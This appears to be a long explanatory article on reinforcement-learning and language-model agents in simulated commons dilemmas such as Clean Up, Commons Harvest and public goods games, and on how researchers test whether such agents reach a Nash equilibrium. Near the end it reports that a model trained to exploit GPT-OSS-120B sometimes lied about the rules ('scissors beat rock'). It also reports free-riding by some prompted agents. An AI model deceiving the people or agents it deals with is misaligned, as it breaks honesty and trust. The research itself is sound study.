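SocialJax provides the clearest current comparison. Guo and colleagues trained agents with PPO, first rewarding each agent for its own results and then rewarding every agent for the whole group's. Clean Up and the Commons Harvest games had seven agents each, and the other games had two to six. The table gives average returns.

| Game | What cooperation involves | Own reward | Group reward |
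|---|---|---|---|
| Commons Harvest, open map | Leaving apples to regrow | 67 | 420 |
| Commons Harvest, rooms with one entrance | Leaving apples to regrow | 71 | 338 |
| Commons Harvest, rooms with two entrances | Leaving apples to regrow | 69 | 342 |
| Clean Up | Cleaning the river | 0 | 970 |
| Coins | Leaving coins that belong to the other agent | 39 | 164 |
| Gift Refinement | Giving away tokens, which triples them | 105 | 505 |
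| Mushrooms | Eating mushrooms that reward others | 232 | 398 |
| Coop Mining | Mining gold together instead of iron alone | 446 | 726 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma Arena | Collecting cooperative tokens | 144 | 227 |

Clean Up matches the simple prediction exactly, with no apples. In the three Commons Harvest games, self-interested agents earned 16 to 21 percent of what agents with a group reward earned. On the open map, they left about one apple on average, compared with 24 under the group reward. The main runs used one network for all agents, which isn't strictly independent learning, but separate networks produced nearly identical learning curves.

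Mohamed and colleagues found the same pattern with separate PPO agents. Groups of five rarely cleaned the river, and groups of seven overharvested. The best of the paper's own methods, which makes agents give weight to how others are doing, doubled the harvest, and its agents ate their apples four times later on average. The paper also tests Escape Room, where an agent that pulls a lever loses 1 and can only help others to leave. Theory predicts that self-interested agents won't pull it, and they never learned to. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) reports that all but one of the language models it tested performed close to a greedy baseline in a related orchard.

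Unlike the walls in Perolat's maps, the rooms in SocialJax barely helped self-interested agents, even though an agent can guard an entrance with a beam. This may be because apples regrow much more slowly in SocialJax. By the rough calculation above, sparing the last apple is worth only 1.2 apples even to a sole owner, so an agent has less to gain from defending a territory. The two studies also used different algorithms and different penalties for being hit, which may also contribute to the difference.

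The rooms did limit the damage that one greedy agent could do among cooperators. On the open map, one greedy agent sharply reduced everyone else's harvest. With two rooms, it took more than one to do this, because after stripping the first room, a greedy agent had to find the entrance to the second and walk there. A payoff table could include the smaller losses, but it wouldn't show that distance made them smaller.

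The group-reward column doesn't show the social optimum either, because agents can fall well short of it even when they have no conflict of interest. In Clean Up, agents earned 1,780 when they valued a reward to another agent half as much as their own, nearly twice what they earned under a full group reward. An agent that receives the whole group's reward has trouble telling which of its moves helped, and it can benefit from others' work while doing nothing.

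### When some agents clean anyway

Self-interested agents sometimes keep the river from clogging. Wei and colleagues trained pairs of them in Clean Up, ten times on the standard game and ten times on a harder version in which cleaning failed half the time. In all twenty runs, one agent became a cleaner and the other a free-rider.

This outcome is better than the predicted one, in which nobody cleans, but it doesn't require generosity, because an agent whose partner never cleans has to clean or go without apples. The split resembles the equilibrium of the square-root game in which one agent contributes all 4 units and the others contribute nothing.

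The self-interested pairs' behaviour may still not be an equilibrium of the full game. In the harder version, these pairs collected about 120 apples per episode. Pairs trained to take fairness and each other's rewards into account collected about 310, and both agents cleaned in nine of ten runs. Even a free-rider that ate all 120 apples would have earned less than the average of 155 per agent in the second group. It might therefore have gained by helping to clean, although the experiment doesn't show what would happen if it alone changed its behaviour.

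Cleaning is harder to start in larger groups. In the SocialJax version, apples grow only if at least three of the seven agents clean, so an agent that cleans alone earns nothing from it. Nobody cleaning is therefore an equilibrium of the simplified game, and exactly three agents cleaning may be another. The zero in the table is consistent with the first equilibrium, but it would also be consistent with agents never finding the second because three of them would have had to start cleaning together.

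A division of labour can also appear among agents that aren't purely selfish. In one of the groups of five that Mohamed and colleagues trained, every agent valued the others' average reward. The group collected 1,530 apples, but two agents did 96 percent of the cleaning and the poorest earned nothing.

### People in Clean Up

McKee and colleagues had 120 people play Clean Up for money in groups of five. Each group played 14 rounds of about two minutes each. Players could recognise one another and see how much each had cleaned in seven of the rounds, and were anonymous in the other seven. The researchers classed anyone who spent at least 76 steps of a round cleaning as a cooperator in that round. The table shows how many apples players collected on average.

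| What the other four did | Player cleaned | Player didn't clean |
|---|---|---|
| None cleaned | 150 | 110 |
| All cleaned | 372 | 466 |

If these averages reflect the choices each player faced, the simple prediction fails for this version of the game. Universal free-riding wasn't an equilibrium, because a player gained 40 apples by cleaning when nobody else did. Universal cleaning wasn't one either, because a player gained 94 by stopping. Any equilibrium in which each player simply cleans or doesn't would therefore include both cleaners and free-riders. But people chose for themselves whether to clean, so the rounds with a lone cleaner may have differed in other ways.

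The rules also made the task easier than in most of the simulations. Each round began with a clean river and a full orchard, and apples could grow until 60 percent of the river was polluted. The human totals therefore can't be compared directly with those of self-interested agents.

People cleaned more and collected more apples when they could recognise one another. They took turns at the river instead of dividing it into territories, and groups that took turns more earned more. McKee and colleagues attribute this to concern for reputation. They reproduced the pattern in actor-critic agents by adding a penalty for cleaning less than the group's average and a smaller one for cleaning more. But recognisable players who meet for seven rounds can also respond to one another's earlier actions, so some of the cooperation may have been in their own interest.

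## How can anyone tell whether trained agents are at an equilibrium?

In a small game, a researcher can calculate what an agent would gain by changing its strategy, as Herings and colleagues did for their Q-learners. Nobody can do this exactly for a grid world. Rewards that level off during training don't prove that the agents have reached an equilibrium.

But a reward curve that levels off is weak evidence of an equilibrium. An agent that learns alone usually earns more as it gets better, whereas Perolat points out that a group of learners can become more skilled while their rewards stay flat or fall. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) trained self-interested agents with three different algorithms on an open map of Commons Harvest. Agents trained with each algorithm collected about 16 apples each, while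 agents that moved at random collected 30. The three results may be similar because the agents reached an equilibrium every time, or because they failed to find the same better strategy every time. To find out, a researcher has to look for a change of strategy that would benefit one agent while the others keep theirs.

### Retraining one agent

The most direct test is to freeze the policies of all agents but one, retrain that one from scratch, and compare its reward with what it earned before. The gain estimates the agent's regret, which here means the difference between what it earns and what its best response would earn. The survey *Policy Space Response Oracles* (2024) explains that a group is at a Nash equilibrium exactly when every agent's regret is zero, so the researcher has to repeat the test for each agent unless the agents are interchangeable. In the Clean Up pairs where one agent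 cleaned the river and the other didn't, retraining only the cleaner couldn't show whether the free-rider would gain by helping.

Freezing the others also makes learning easier, because the agent faces an environment with fixed rules. Alice and Bob, the two Q-learners without memory, kept cooperating because their estimates rose and fell together. If a researcher freezes Bob's policy while he favours cooperating, Alice will learn that defecting earns her more, because Bob no longer switches when she does. A frozen policy can still react to what it observes, so frozen agents that play the grim strategy will punish a defector, as they should in a test for Nash equilibrium.

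A gain larger than chance variation proves that the group was not at an equilibrium. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports such a gain in a two-player competitive game, where a fresh PPO agent won more than 90 percent of its matches against agents trained by independent PPO. Fresh agents also learned to beat the policies from every other method in the comparison, so none of the methods had come close to an equilibrium.

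If the retrained agent gains nothing, the group may be at an equilibrium, or the training may have been too weak. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) tested a trained agent in games where they knew the best possible gain, to measure how much of it the agent missed. Their agent searched through possible moves before choosing one, which makes it stronger than an ordinary learner. With neural networks, it found between 86 and 97 percent of the possible gain in two small games. In a much larger poker game, it found only 69 percent against an opponent that matches every bet, even though few opponents are easier to predict.

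An ordinary learner can miss more of the possible gain. In the 2021 tests by Leibo and colleagues, one agent trained for up to a billion steps in a game about claiming territory, against eight opponents with frozen policies. It earned 60.5. Agents that had used the same algorithm but had never met these opponents earned 60.4, so there seemed to be nothing to gain. But agents that had trained elsewhere with another algorithm, V-MPO, earned 94.2. Leibo and colleagues suggest that similar failures in other games occurred because an agent that trains against frozen opponents faces skilled ones from the start, whereas agents that train together improve at the same pace.

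*Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) therefore treats the measured gain as a lower bound. Repeating the test during training gives a little more information. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), a fresh agent played three-player Liar's Poker against two frozen copies of a trained one. The fresh agent earned about 1.0 per round against an early version and about 0.25 against later ones. The later versions may have been closer to an equilibrium, or just harder to learn to beat.

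A group can also pass the test without playing well. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) warns that agents can be hard to exploit just because they all unite against anyone who deviates. In a commons, such agents could be at a Nash equilibrium and still have a poor harvest.

### Choosing between a few policies

Another approach, empirical game-theoretic analysis, replaces the full game with a smaller one in which each agent's only move is to choose a policy. The researcher picks a few trained policies and simulates groups that use them in different proportions. With two policies, the results can be plotted on a Schelling diagram. The table below gives the same information as such a diagram, with invented payoffs for four agents that share an orchard.

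| Other agents that are restrained | Agent is restrained | Agent is greedy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3 |
| 1 | 8 | 7 |
| 2 | 10 | 12 |
| 3 | 12 | 15 |

Suppose two agents are restrained and two are greedy. Each restrained agent has one other restrained agent in the group, so it earns 8 and would earn 7 if it switched. Each greedy agent is grouped with two restrained agents, so it earns 12 and would earn 10 if it switched. No agent gains by switching, so this is an equilibrium. The group earns 40, compared with 48 if everyone were restrained.

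On the diagram, restraint pays better when at most one other agent is restrained, and greed pays better otherwise, so the equilibrium lies where the two lines cross. If the greedy line were higher everywhere, the only equilibrium would be for everyone to be greedy.

Now suppose a third policy harvests slowly and then strips the orchard just before the episode ends. If a restrained agent in the two-and-two group could earn 9 by switching to it, the group is not at an equilibrium of the full game. The table doesn't show this because it has no column for the third policy.

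The error can be large. *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2021) found that agents at an equilibrium of the small game can have a lot of regret in the full one, in extreme cases more than at any other combination of the same policies. One remedy is to train a new agent against the equilibrium of the small game, add its policy to the table if it does better, and solve the table again. The survey *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024) explains that adding strategies step by step eventually approaches the full game. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Validate Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2016) uses a trained agent in this way to check equilibria in a simulated market. However, this method can't add policies that the learner doesn't find.

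Even for one orchard, the results depend heavily on which policies are compared. Perolat compared agents that used the beam with agents that didn't, after 500 and after 3,000 episodes of training. In the diagram for 500 episodes, every agent that gave up the beam lowered the rewards of all the others. In the diagram for 3,000 episodes, once more than five agents had given it up, each further agent that did so raised the rewards of those still using it and lowered the rewards of the rest. Perolat also drew diagrams for fast and slow agents, patient and impatient ones, and agents with large and small networks. Each diagram describes a different small game rather than the full game.

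Hughes and colleagues produced distinct cooperating and defecting policies by changing the environment. In Clean Up, they took away some agents' ability to clean and gave the rest a small group reward. In Commons Harvest, they stopped some agents from picking apples where few were left. The resulting diagrams show that cooperation and defection conflict, but they don't show that self-interested agents would learn either policy, since an agent that can't clean hasn't chosen to free-ride.

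### Changing the incentives

A researcher can also change the agents' rewards and watch how they respond. If agents overharvest because it pays, they should stop when it no longer does. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, have agents share their rewards. Each agent keeps a share s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others. In a group of n agents, an agent's reward becomes

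s × own reward + (1 − s) / (n − 1) × total reward of the others

Agents are purely self-interested at s = 1, and each receives the group's average reward at s = 1/n. The self-interest level of a game is the largest s at which every agent prefers to cooperate, so a low level means agents are strongly tempted to defect.

For a public goods game, this level can be calculated. Suppose the pool multiplies contributions by k. An agent that contributes one token gives up 1 and brings k/n to every agent, including itself. After sharing, it bears only s of the cost. It still receives k/n in total, because everyone gains the same amount and the shares it receives add up to 1. Contributing therefore pays when

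s < k/n

In the four-agent linear game with a multiplier of 1.6, the threshold is 0.4, the same as the return per unit.

Willis and colleagues use a version with two multipliers, a higher one for contributions up to a certain amount and a lower one for anything above it. Suppose four agents have one token each, and the multiplier is 2.4 for the first half of an agent's token and 1.6 for the second half. At equilibrium, agents contribute nothing when s is above 0.6, half a token when it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and the whole token when it is below 0.4. Agents that contribute half a token at s = 0.5 are therefore at the equilibrium, though they might look as if they had only partly learned to cooperate.

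### Sharing rewards in Commons Harvest and Clean Up

No such formula exists for a grid world, so Willis and colleagues estimated the level by training PPO agents with separate networks. They began with one agent and added others one at a time until the group was complete. During this phase, each agent earned only its own reward. They then lowered s in steps. Each stage lasted 9,000 episodes, and they repeated the whole process five times. They started from self-interested agents because, if sharing can make even these agents cooperate, the result is less likely to depend on a lucky start.

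In Commons Harvest, a single agent collected the most apples. Groups of two to four still did well in all five runs, but groups of five to seven quickly ate all the apples, so none could regrow and the harvest collapsed. This fits the incentives, since each agent bears a smaller share of the damage in a larger group.

The table shows how the average total reward of seven agents changed as they shared more, for the values of s nearest the threshold in each game.

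| Share kept (s) | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 208 | – |
| 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 524 | 4,289 |
| 0.18 | – | 4,313 |

Commons Harvest recovered at s = 0.29. At this share, an agent values an apple it eats 2.5 times as much as one eaten by any particular other agent, so the agents didn't have to care about everyone equally. Results varied much less between runs at s = 0.29 (standard deviation 45) than at s = 0.33 (standard deviation 171).

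Willis and colleagues take the largest s whose result isn't statistically worse than the best one. This puts the self-interest level between 0.29 and 0.33 in Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 in Clean Up. The Clean Up estimate depends on the significance cut-off. They count a result as worse if its p-value is below 0.1, and the p-value at s = 0.29 was 0.06. With the more common cut-off of 0.05, the estimate would have been the same as for Commons Harvest.

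The level also depends on where training starts. Willis and colleagues put agents that had trained alone straight into a full group. These agents learned to cooperate even when s was slightly above the estimated level, although more slowly. A cooperative and a selfish equilibrium may therefore both exist over some range of s. The estimated level would then be the point at which a selfish group can leave the selfish equilibrium, and cooperation would already be possible above it.

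Sharing rewards didn't produce the best outcome either. When every agent received the group's average, seven agents in Commons Harvest collected less in total than one agent had alone. They would all have earned more if one had harvested the way the single agent did and the other six had stayed away. But all of them would have had to change together, so this doesn't prove that they were away from an equilibrium.

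Schelling diagrams suggest that agents in Commons Harvest face a real conflict between individual and group reward. Willis and colleagues compared a policy trained without sharing with one trained at the self-interest level. An agent always earned more by using the first policy, however many others used the second, but the group always earned less as a result. The agents had also learned to harvest sustainably when alone, so they probably didn't overharvest out of ignorance.

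In Clean Up, the self-interested agents did clean. In one recording, three of them cleaned the river at the start of the episode, left when apples appeared, and came back when apples stopped growing. After the group learned to share, one of the three cleaned full time and lived on its share of the others' apples. The "defectors" in this study's Schelling diagram also cleaned, but they let the river get dirtier than the "cooperators" did before starting, whereas defectors in the diagram by Hughes and colleagues couldn't clean at all.

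### The mushroom game

The third game, Externality Mushrooms, looks like a public goods game. Five agents eat mushrooms of different colours. A red mushroom gives a reward of 1 to the agent that eats it. A green one gives 2, split equally among all five, so the eater gets 0.4. A blue one gives 3, split among the other four. Eating an orange one destroys red mushrooms and reduces the eater's reward by 0.1.

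*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), which describes the rules, classes the game as a social dilemma in which everyone feels the effect of an action immediately. But some effects come much later, because what agents eat affects what grows next. Green mushrooms can grow back only after an agent eats a green or blue one, and agents that eat only red ones eventually run out of mushrooms.

When Willis and colleagues lowered s in this game, the group's total reward fell slightly instead of rising. To find out why, they drew a Schelling diagram with two sets of policies. Agents in both sets had trained only on their own rewards, and the sets differed only in the order of training. One set came from the usual procedure of starting with one agent and adding others. The other set had trained in a group of five from the beginning, and its agents ate almost nothing but red mushrooms.

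Agents generally earned more for themselves with the first set of policies, which led them to eat more green mushrooms. An agent that eats a green mushroom helps more grow, and it receives a reward of 0.4 each time another agent eats one. These rewards arrive many steps later, and PPO didn't credit them to the original choice. The group's total was highest when four agents used the first set and one used the second. The game therefore doesn't meet the definition of a social dilemma, which requires every additional cooperator to raise the group's total.

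Adding agents gradually probably helped because a green mushroom is worth 2/n to the agent that eats it in a group of n. A lone agent gets 2 from it, twice as much as from a red one. With two agents, both colours are worth 1 to the eater. Agents could therefore learn to eat green mushrooms while the immediate reward was high, and keep eating them in larger groups, where the benefit came mostly from later mushroom growth.

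Willis and colleagues call the red-eating outcome an equilibrium with low individual rewards, but it isn't a Nash equilibrium, because they also find that an agent would benefit from switching to the other policy. To an observer, it would look just like a tragedy of the commons, because the agents behaved selfishly, all got low rewards and had stopped changing. Unlike in a real tragedy of the commons, though, the agents were failing to serve their own interests.

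Other tests could easily have seemed to confirm the wrong explanation. If a researcher had frozen four red-eating agents and trained a fifth with PPO as before, the fifth would probably have learned to eat red mushrooms too. The researcher would have measured no gain, and the agents would have appeared to be at an equilibrium.

The researchers could also have drawn the wrong conclusion from reward sharing if they had started from the red-eating agents. When an agent keeps a share s of its reward, eating a red mushroom is immediately worth s to it, while a green one is still worth 0.4. Below s = 0.4, a green mushroom is worth more immediately, ignoring digestion time. The agents would probably have switched to green, and the group would have recovered. The researchers might then have reported a self-interest level of about 0.4 for a game that isn't a dilemma.

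If a group recovers when its agents share rewards, the agents may have had a conflict of interest, or they may have needed an earlier signal. Similarly, Hughes and colleagues found that penalties for inequality no longer helped when they were delayed.

### How many other results could be affected?

No one seems to have counted how often researchers have mistaken a failure to learn for a social dilemma. The mistake is most likely when self-interested agents earn little, the benefit of acting differently comes late, and nobody has checked whether a single agent could earn more by changing its behavior. Many experiments in simulated commons meet these conditions.

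In SocialJax's mushroom game, self-interested agents earned much less than agents that received the group's reward. Some of the difference could come from agents missing the delayed benefit of green mushrooms, rather than from selfishness. The result from Willis and colleagues doesn't settle the question, because their version of the game may differ in detail from the one in SocialJax.

Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, trained four self-interested actor-critic agents on a small map of the game Clean Up. The agents earned almost nothing, and Kong and colleagues describe this as an equilibrium of defection. But in another of their experiments on this game, one agent did all the cleaning and the other three ate the apples, so one cleaner is enough to make apples grow. An agent in the failed group could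 probably have earned more by cleaning for a while and then eating some of the apples itself. If so, the group wasn't at an equilibrium.

This version of the game is also hard to learn. Each episode starts with a polluted river and no apples, and an agent has to walk onto each piece of waste to remove it, so it must clean a lot before it gets any reward. Kong and colleagues warn that self-interested learners can settle on behaviour that does not serve their own interests. In the SocialJax version, by contrast, a lone cleaner gains nothing, so a group in which nobody cleans can be at an equilibrium.

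The evidence from Commons Harvest is stronger, because Perolat et al. and Willis et al. both found that a single agent could learn the delayed benefit of restraint. In Willis et al.'s diagram, the greedy policy also received a higher reward than the restrained one against every mixture of the two. A more sophisticated form of restraint might still do better than either policy.

An observer can also mistake a lack of skill for cooperation. Early in training, Perolat's agents kept their orchard healthy only because they were still bad at finding apples.

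One check that needs no further training is to replace an agent in the frozen group with one that has already been trained differently, for example alone, in a smaller group or with shared rewards. If the replacement gets more reward than the original agent did, the group wasn't at an equilibrium. This is essentially how Willis and colleagues discovered the problem in the mushroom game, where training another agent in the same way as the originals would probably have repeated the mistake.

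## Do language models trained by reinforcement follow the equilibrium?

The agents in the earlier simulations learned their games almost from nothing. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, starts with habits learned from human text. It can play a public goods game from a written description alone, which researchers call prompting, or it can also be trained on the game with reinforcement learning. The difference matters because a Nash equilibrium describes agents that try to raise their own payoffs. Training a model on its own reward encourages it to do this, but a prompt may not.

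### What prompted models contribute

In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) ran a public goods game among ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. In each of 20 rounds, every agent had 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute. The return per token contributed was 0.5, so the equilibrium of a single round is to contribute nothing. After each round the agents saw the pool's total, and in some versions they also saw what particular agents had contributed.

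The paper reports the group's discounted payoff, and the contributions can be calculated from it because the group earns 200 + 4C in a round when its agents contribute C tokens in total. The payoffs imply average contributions of about 66 percent when agents saw nobody's individual contributions and about 29 percent when they saw everyone's. People typically contribute 40 to 60 percent in the early rounds of such games and less later, according to *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026).

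Contributions above zero don't rule out an equilibrium here. The prompt mentioned "many rounds" without giving a number, and ten agents playing the grim strategy, in which an agent stops contributing altogether after a shortfall, could sustain full contributions at any discount factor above about 0.11. But the agents don't seem to have played anything like it. Ilami and Heydari found that agents moved their contributions towards those of the peers they could see, mostly downwards. Nor does this match an agent that cares only about the current round, which would never contribute.

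The prompt also explains the payoff without telling the model to maximise it, and adds that everyone ends up better off when contributions are high. A model that contributes 13 tokens may be doing what it thinks it was asked to do. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) found a similar effect in a game about sharing network resources and in another about competing firms. When models were asked for the highest payoff over several rounds and told that the game wasn't zero-sum, they tended to maximise the total payoff instead of approaching the Nash equilibrium.

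How much a model cooperates also depends on its partner. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (Potter, Eisape and colleagues, 2026) tested 276 pairings of 23 open models in four cooperative games, including a five-round public goods game with a return per unit of 0.65. Pairs with more similar internal representations of text cooperated more. The one-round equilibrium contribution is zero for every pair, so it can't explain this difference. The paper also cites studies in which reasoning models, which are trained to work through problems step by step, often free-ride, putting them closer to the equilibrium without any training on the game.

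### Learning from notes

*OpenSocialJax* gives prompted models a clearer goal by stating in each agent's prompt that only that agent's score counts. Each of eight models controlled a team of five agents in versions of Clean Up and Commons Harvest with hidden rules, such as which tools remove which waste. Each team played the same map five times. The models were not trained between trials, but their agents carried notes from one trial to the next, so they could still learn.

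In nearly every Clean Up team, fewer agents did the cleaning as the five trials went on. Some agents wrote that they could rely on others to clean while they harvested, which is free-riding. To examine the incentives, the researchers told some agents to care about the group and others only about themselves. A single group-minded agent among four selfish ones earned more than an agent in an all-selfish team, because apples grow only if someone cleans. Among four group-minded agents, however, a selfish agent earned more than a group-minded one. An equilibrium between the two roles would therefore include both, and cleaning would not fall to zero.

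In Commons Harvest, the selfish role scored higher no matter how many others were group-minded, so the only equilibrium between the roles is for everyone to be selfish. Every team stripped its orchard. Claude Opus 5.5's teams kept theirs alive longest and scored 13.5 points per agent, compared with 8.3 to 10.2 for the other models. But from the third trial on, almost all of its agents concluded that holding back wasn't worthwhile. One wrote, "Saving apples for regrowth rarely pays; eat the good ones before rivals do". Eating them first was probably a best response if the other agents were going to strip the patches anyway.

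The researchers also built mixed teams of five models. In Clean Up, Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning while two of the others almost stopped, and it earned far less than in a team of its own copies. The researchers conclude that it acted against its own interest, but this comparison doesn't show whether it would have gained by stopping. Like the lone payer in the square-root game, it might have earned even less if it had stopped.

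### Training on a model's own reward

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained models on three two-player games of ten rounds each.

- **Repeated prisoner's dilemma.** Each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A lone defector earns 5 and its partner earns nothing.
- **Split No-Comm.** The players divide hats, books and balls. An item is worth 1 or 10 to each player, and both know all the values. Each player demands a quantity of each kind, and if the demands exceed the supply, the game divides the items in proportion to them.
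- **Trust-and-Split.** The players divide ten coins by the same rule. Each coin is worth 10 to one player and 1 to the other, depending on rock-paper-scissors hands that they keep private. They exchange messages before making their demands.

These games have the same conflict between individual and group interest as public goods games, though none of them is one. In the two splitting games, a larger demand always brings a larger share, so demanding everything is a dominant strategy in a single round. If both players do this in Trust-and-Split, each gets five coins, worth 50 to one player and 5 to the other, an average of 27.5. If the player who values the coins less asks for none, the other gets all ten coins, worth 100, and the average is 50.

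Piche and colleagues trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with a version of GRPO, a policy-based method. The model plays several games from the same starting conditions, and training makes it more likely to repeat what it wrote in the games that went better than average. Each player was rewarded only for its own results, but both were copies of the same model, so they weren't strictly independent learners.

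Every model ended up at or near the selfish payoffs in every game. The table gives the average reward per round for Qwen-2.5-7B, along with results for Advantage Alignment, the paper's alternative method.

| Game | Both always selfish | Trained on own reward | Advantage Alignment | Full cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 1.0 | 2.96 | 3 |
| Split No-Comm | 82.5 | 83.5 | 109.8 | 127.5 |
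| Trust-and-Split | 27.5 | 27.5 | 41.6 | 50 |

In Split No-Comm, the models learned to demand as much as possible of every item, even those they valued less. In Trust-and-Split, they told each other the truth about their hands and then demanded all the coins.

The evidence is mixed on whether the models start out cooperative, as Piche and colleagues describe them. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model initially earned more than 1 per round, but two players choosing at random would also do so, averaging 2.25. In the splitting games, the Qwen models briefly earned more than the selfish payoff before falling back to it, while the Llama and Gemma models started with low rewards and went straight to selfish play.

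### An equilibrium, but not the only one

The selfish payoffs alone don't prove that the models reached an equilibrium. Two players using tit-for-tat can get stuck in mutual defection and earn 1 each per round. Either would gain by cooperating, because the other would then cooperate too. Establishing an equilibrium therefore requires knowing how a trained model responds when the other player cooperates.

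Trust-and-Split provides this evidence. Piche and colleagues paired the selfish models with models trained on the sum of both players' rewards. These partners usually gave way to the player who valued the coins more. The selfish models earned 50.6 per round, close to the 52.5 they would get by always demanding everything from a partner that always gave way. They took advantage of generosity instead of returning it, so a partner had nothing to gain by being generous. The outcome was therefore very close to a Nash equilibrium, the same equilibrium as in a single-round game. The evidence for the other two games is weaker because it comes only from the payoffs and the models' typical play.

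These games have other equilibria when players can react to earlier rounds, and Advantage Alignment steers training towards cooperative ones. An action's advantage is how much better it turned out than average. Standard training reinforces an action according to the player's own advantage. Advantage Alignment adds a second term:

β × γ × (partner's advantage now) × (discounted sum of own past advantages)

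Here β sets the strength of the extra term and γ is the discount factor. Suppose β is 0.5 and γ is 0.9, as in the prisoner's dilemma, and an action has an advantage of −1 for the player and 4 for its partner. Standard training discourages the action. If the player's advantage in the only earlier round was 2, the extra term is 0.5 × 0.9 × 4 × (0.9 × 2) = 3.24, and training encourages the action. If the earlier advantage was −2, the extra term is −3.24, and training discourages the action even more. The model therefore learns to help its partner when its own play has been going well and to stop when it hasn't. The method needs the partner's rewards during training, which an independent learner doesn't have, but the trained model can play without them.

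The next table shows what each type of model earned in Trust-and-Split against each type of partner.

| Model | Partner trained on the sum | Partner trained on its own reward | Partner trained with Advantage Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the sum | 49.9 | 17.5 | 37.1 |
| Trained on its own reward | 50.6 | 27.5 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | 44.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 |

The selfish model earns the most against a selfish partner, and the Advantage Alignment model earns the most against an Advantage Alignment partner. Both pairings would therefore be equilibria if players could choose only among these three policies. The training method determined which one the models reached.

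Piche and colleagues also tested policies outside the table by freezing an Advantage Alignment model and training a new model against it to maximize the new model's own reward. The new model learned to cooperate, though a stronger learner might have found a way to exploit the frozen model. The same kind of training did produce a model that exploited GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model that had not been trained on the game. After about 50 training steps, the new model began to earn more at GPT-OSS-120B's expense, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock.

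Advantage Alignment didn't always work. In each splitting game, two of eight runs ended at the selfish payoff. If those two runs earned 27.5 in Trust-and-Split, the other six averaged about 46. It also failed in all three runs with Olmo 3, a model from another family, which began to produce malformed text.

### Does more training lead to the equilibrium?

These results support the idea that training a language model on its own reward moves it towards equilibrium. All the model families ended up acting selfishly. Piche and colleagues found no difference when the number of rounds was random, so knowing that the game ends after ten rounds doesn't explain the selfishness. GRPO also doesn't store an estimate of each action's value, so it can't have the outdated Q-values that kept Q-learners cooperating.

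But a model trained this way doesn't always become selfish. It learned to defect when trained against a copy of itself, but to cooperate when trained against a frozen partner that returned cooperation. In both cases it moved towards a best response to its partner, so predicting zero cooperation also requires an assumption about how the partner behaves. All three games have a dominant strategy in a single round, which makes the selfish equilibrium unusually easy to find.

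No study seems to have trained more than two language models on a common pool, each for its own reward. The closest is *Avalon-M1* (2026), which trains models on collective rewards. In a public goods game, the smaller model's contributions peaked at training step 100, collapsed at step 150 and only partly recovered by step 200. When agents could punish one another, its contributions stayed near the maximum throughout. In another game, eight agents could keep their tokens, give them to their own team or put them in a pool for everyone, and that pool never received more than 1 percent of the tokens.

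An agent that had fully learned to maximise the group's reward would contribute everything in a linear public goods game, so these models had not finished learning to do that. The two-player results may not carry over to larger groups, because an agent that punishes a free-rider by contributing less to a shared pool also hurts the other members.

### Do the models recognise the game?

Public goods games and the prisoner's dilemma are common in textbooks, so a model may be repeating what it has read about them instead of responding to the payoffs. This is a serious problem for the prompted experiments. Ilami and Heydari call the game a "public goods game" in their prompt. In a sample dialogue from Potter and colleagues, one model names the game on its own and contributes 20 of its 100 dollars, while its partner contributes 50. Recognizing the game could raise or lower contributions, since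 textbooks explain why free-riding is profitable and also report that people often contribute.

A language model may still be able to recognize a game when the rules are hidden. *OpenSocialJax* draws its hidden rules from tens of millions of combinations, but one of its prompts still includes the game's name, "Clean Up", and an explanation that cleaning the river helps everyone.

Piche and colleagues took more care to keep models from recognising the prisoner's dilemma, removing its name and calling the two actions A and B. A model could still recognise the payoffs, but the models also became selfish in Trust-and-Split, a game the researchers invented for the study. Recognising a game may speed up learning or affect how a model plays at first, but it doesn't easily explain why the same training produced defection against one partner and cooperation against another.

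For prompted models, a better test would keep the wording and change the numbers. If the multiplier in Ilami and Heydari's game were 12 instead of 5, each contributed token would return 1.2 tokens to its contributor, and contributing everything would be the dominant strategy. A model that still contributed about 66 percent would be responding to the description rather than the incentives.

### Rewards designed around an equilibrium

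A designer can also choose rewards that make cooperation the equilibrium. *Everyone Contributes!* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) does this for language models that take turns working on a shared task. Each model sees the earlier models' output before adding its own, and its contribution is measured by an evaluator's score for the quality of what it adds. The reward used for the proofs gives each model an equal share of a group reward that grows with the total contribution, and deducts an amount for the model's own contribution. A model also gets a bonus for contributing after a predecessor that contributed a lot, and all the models are penalized if the group misses a target.

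In the paper's worked example, three models can each contribute between 0 and 1, and the calculated equilibrium is contributions of 0.267, 1 and 1. The paper computes these numbers numerically, but they can be explained simply if contributing a unit reduces the contributor's reward by 1. The contributor gets 0.6 back through the shared reward, for a net loss of 0.4. For each unit it contributes, the second model also gets a bonus of 1.5 times the first model's contribution, which covers the loss once the first model contributes 0.4 / 1.5 = 0.267. The first model gets no bonus because it has no predecessor, and it contributes just enough to make full contribution worthwhile for the second. The second model's full contribution then gives the third a large enough bonus to contribute fully.

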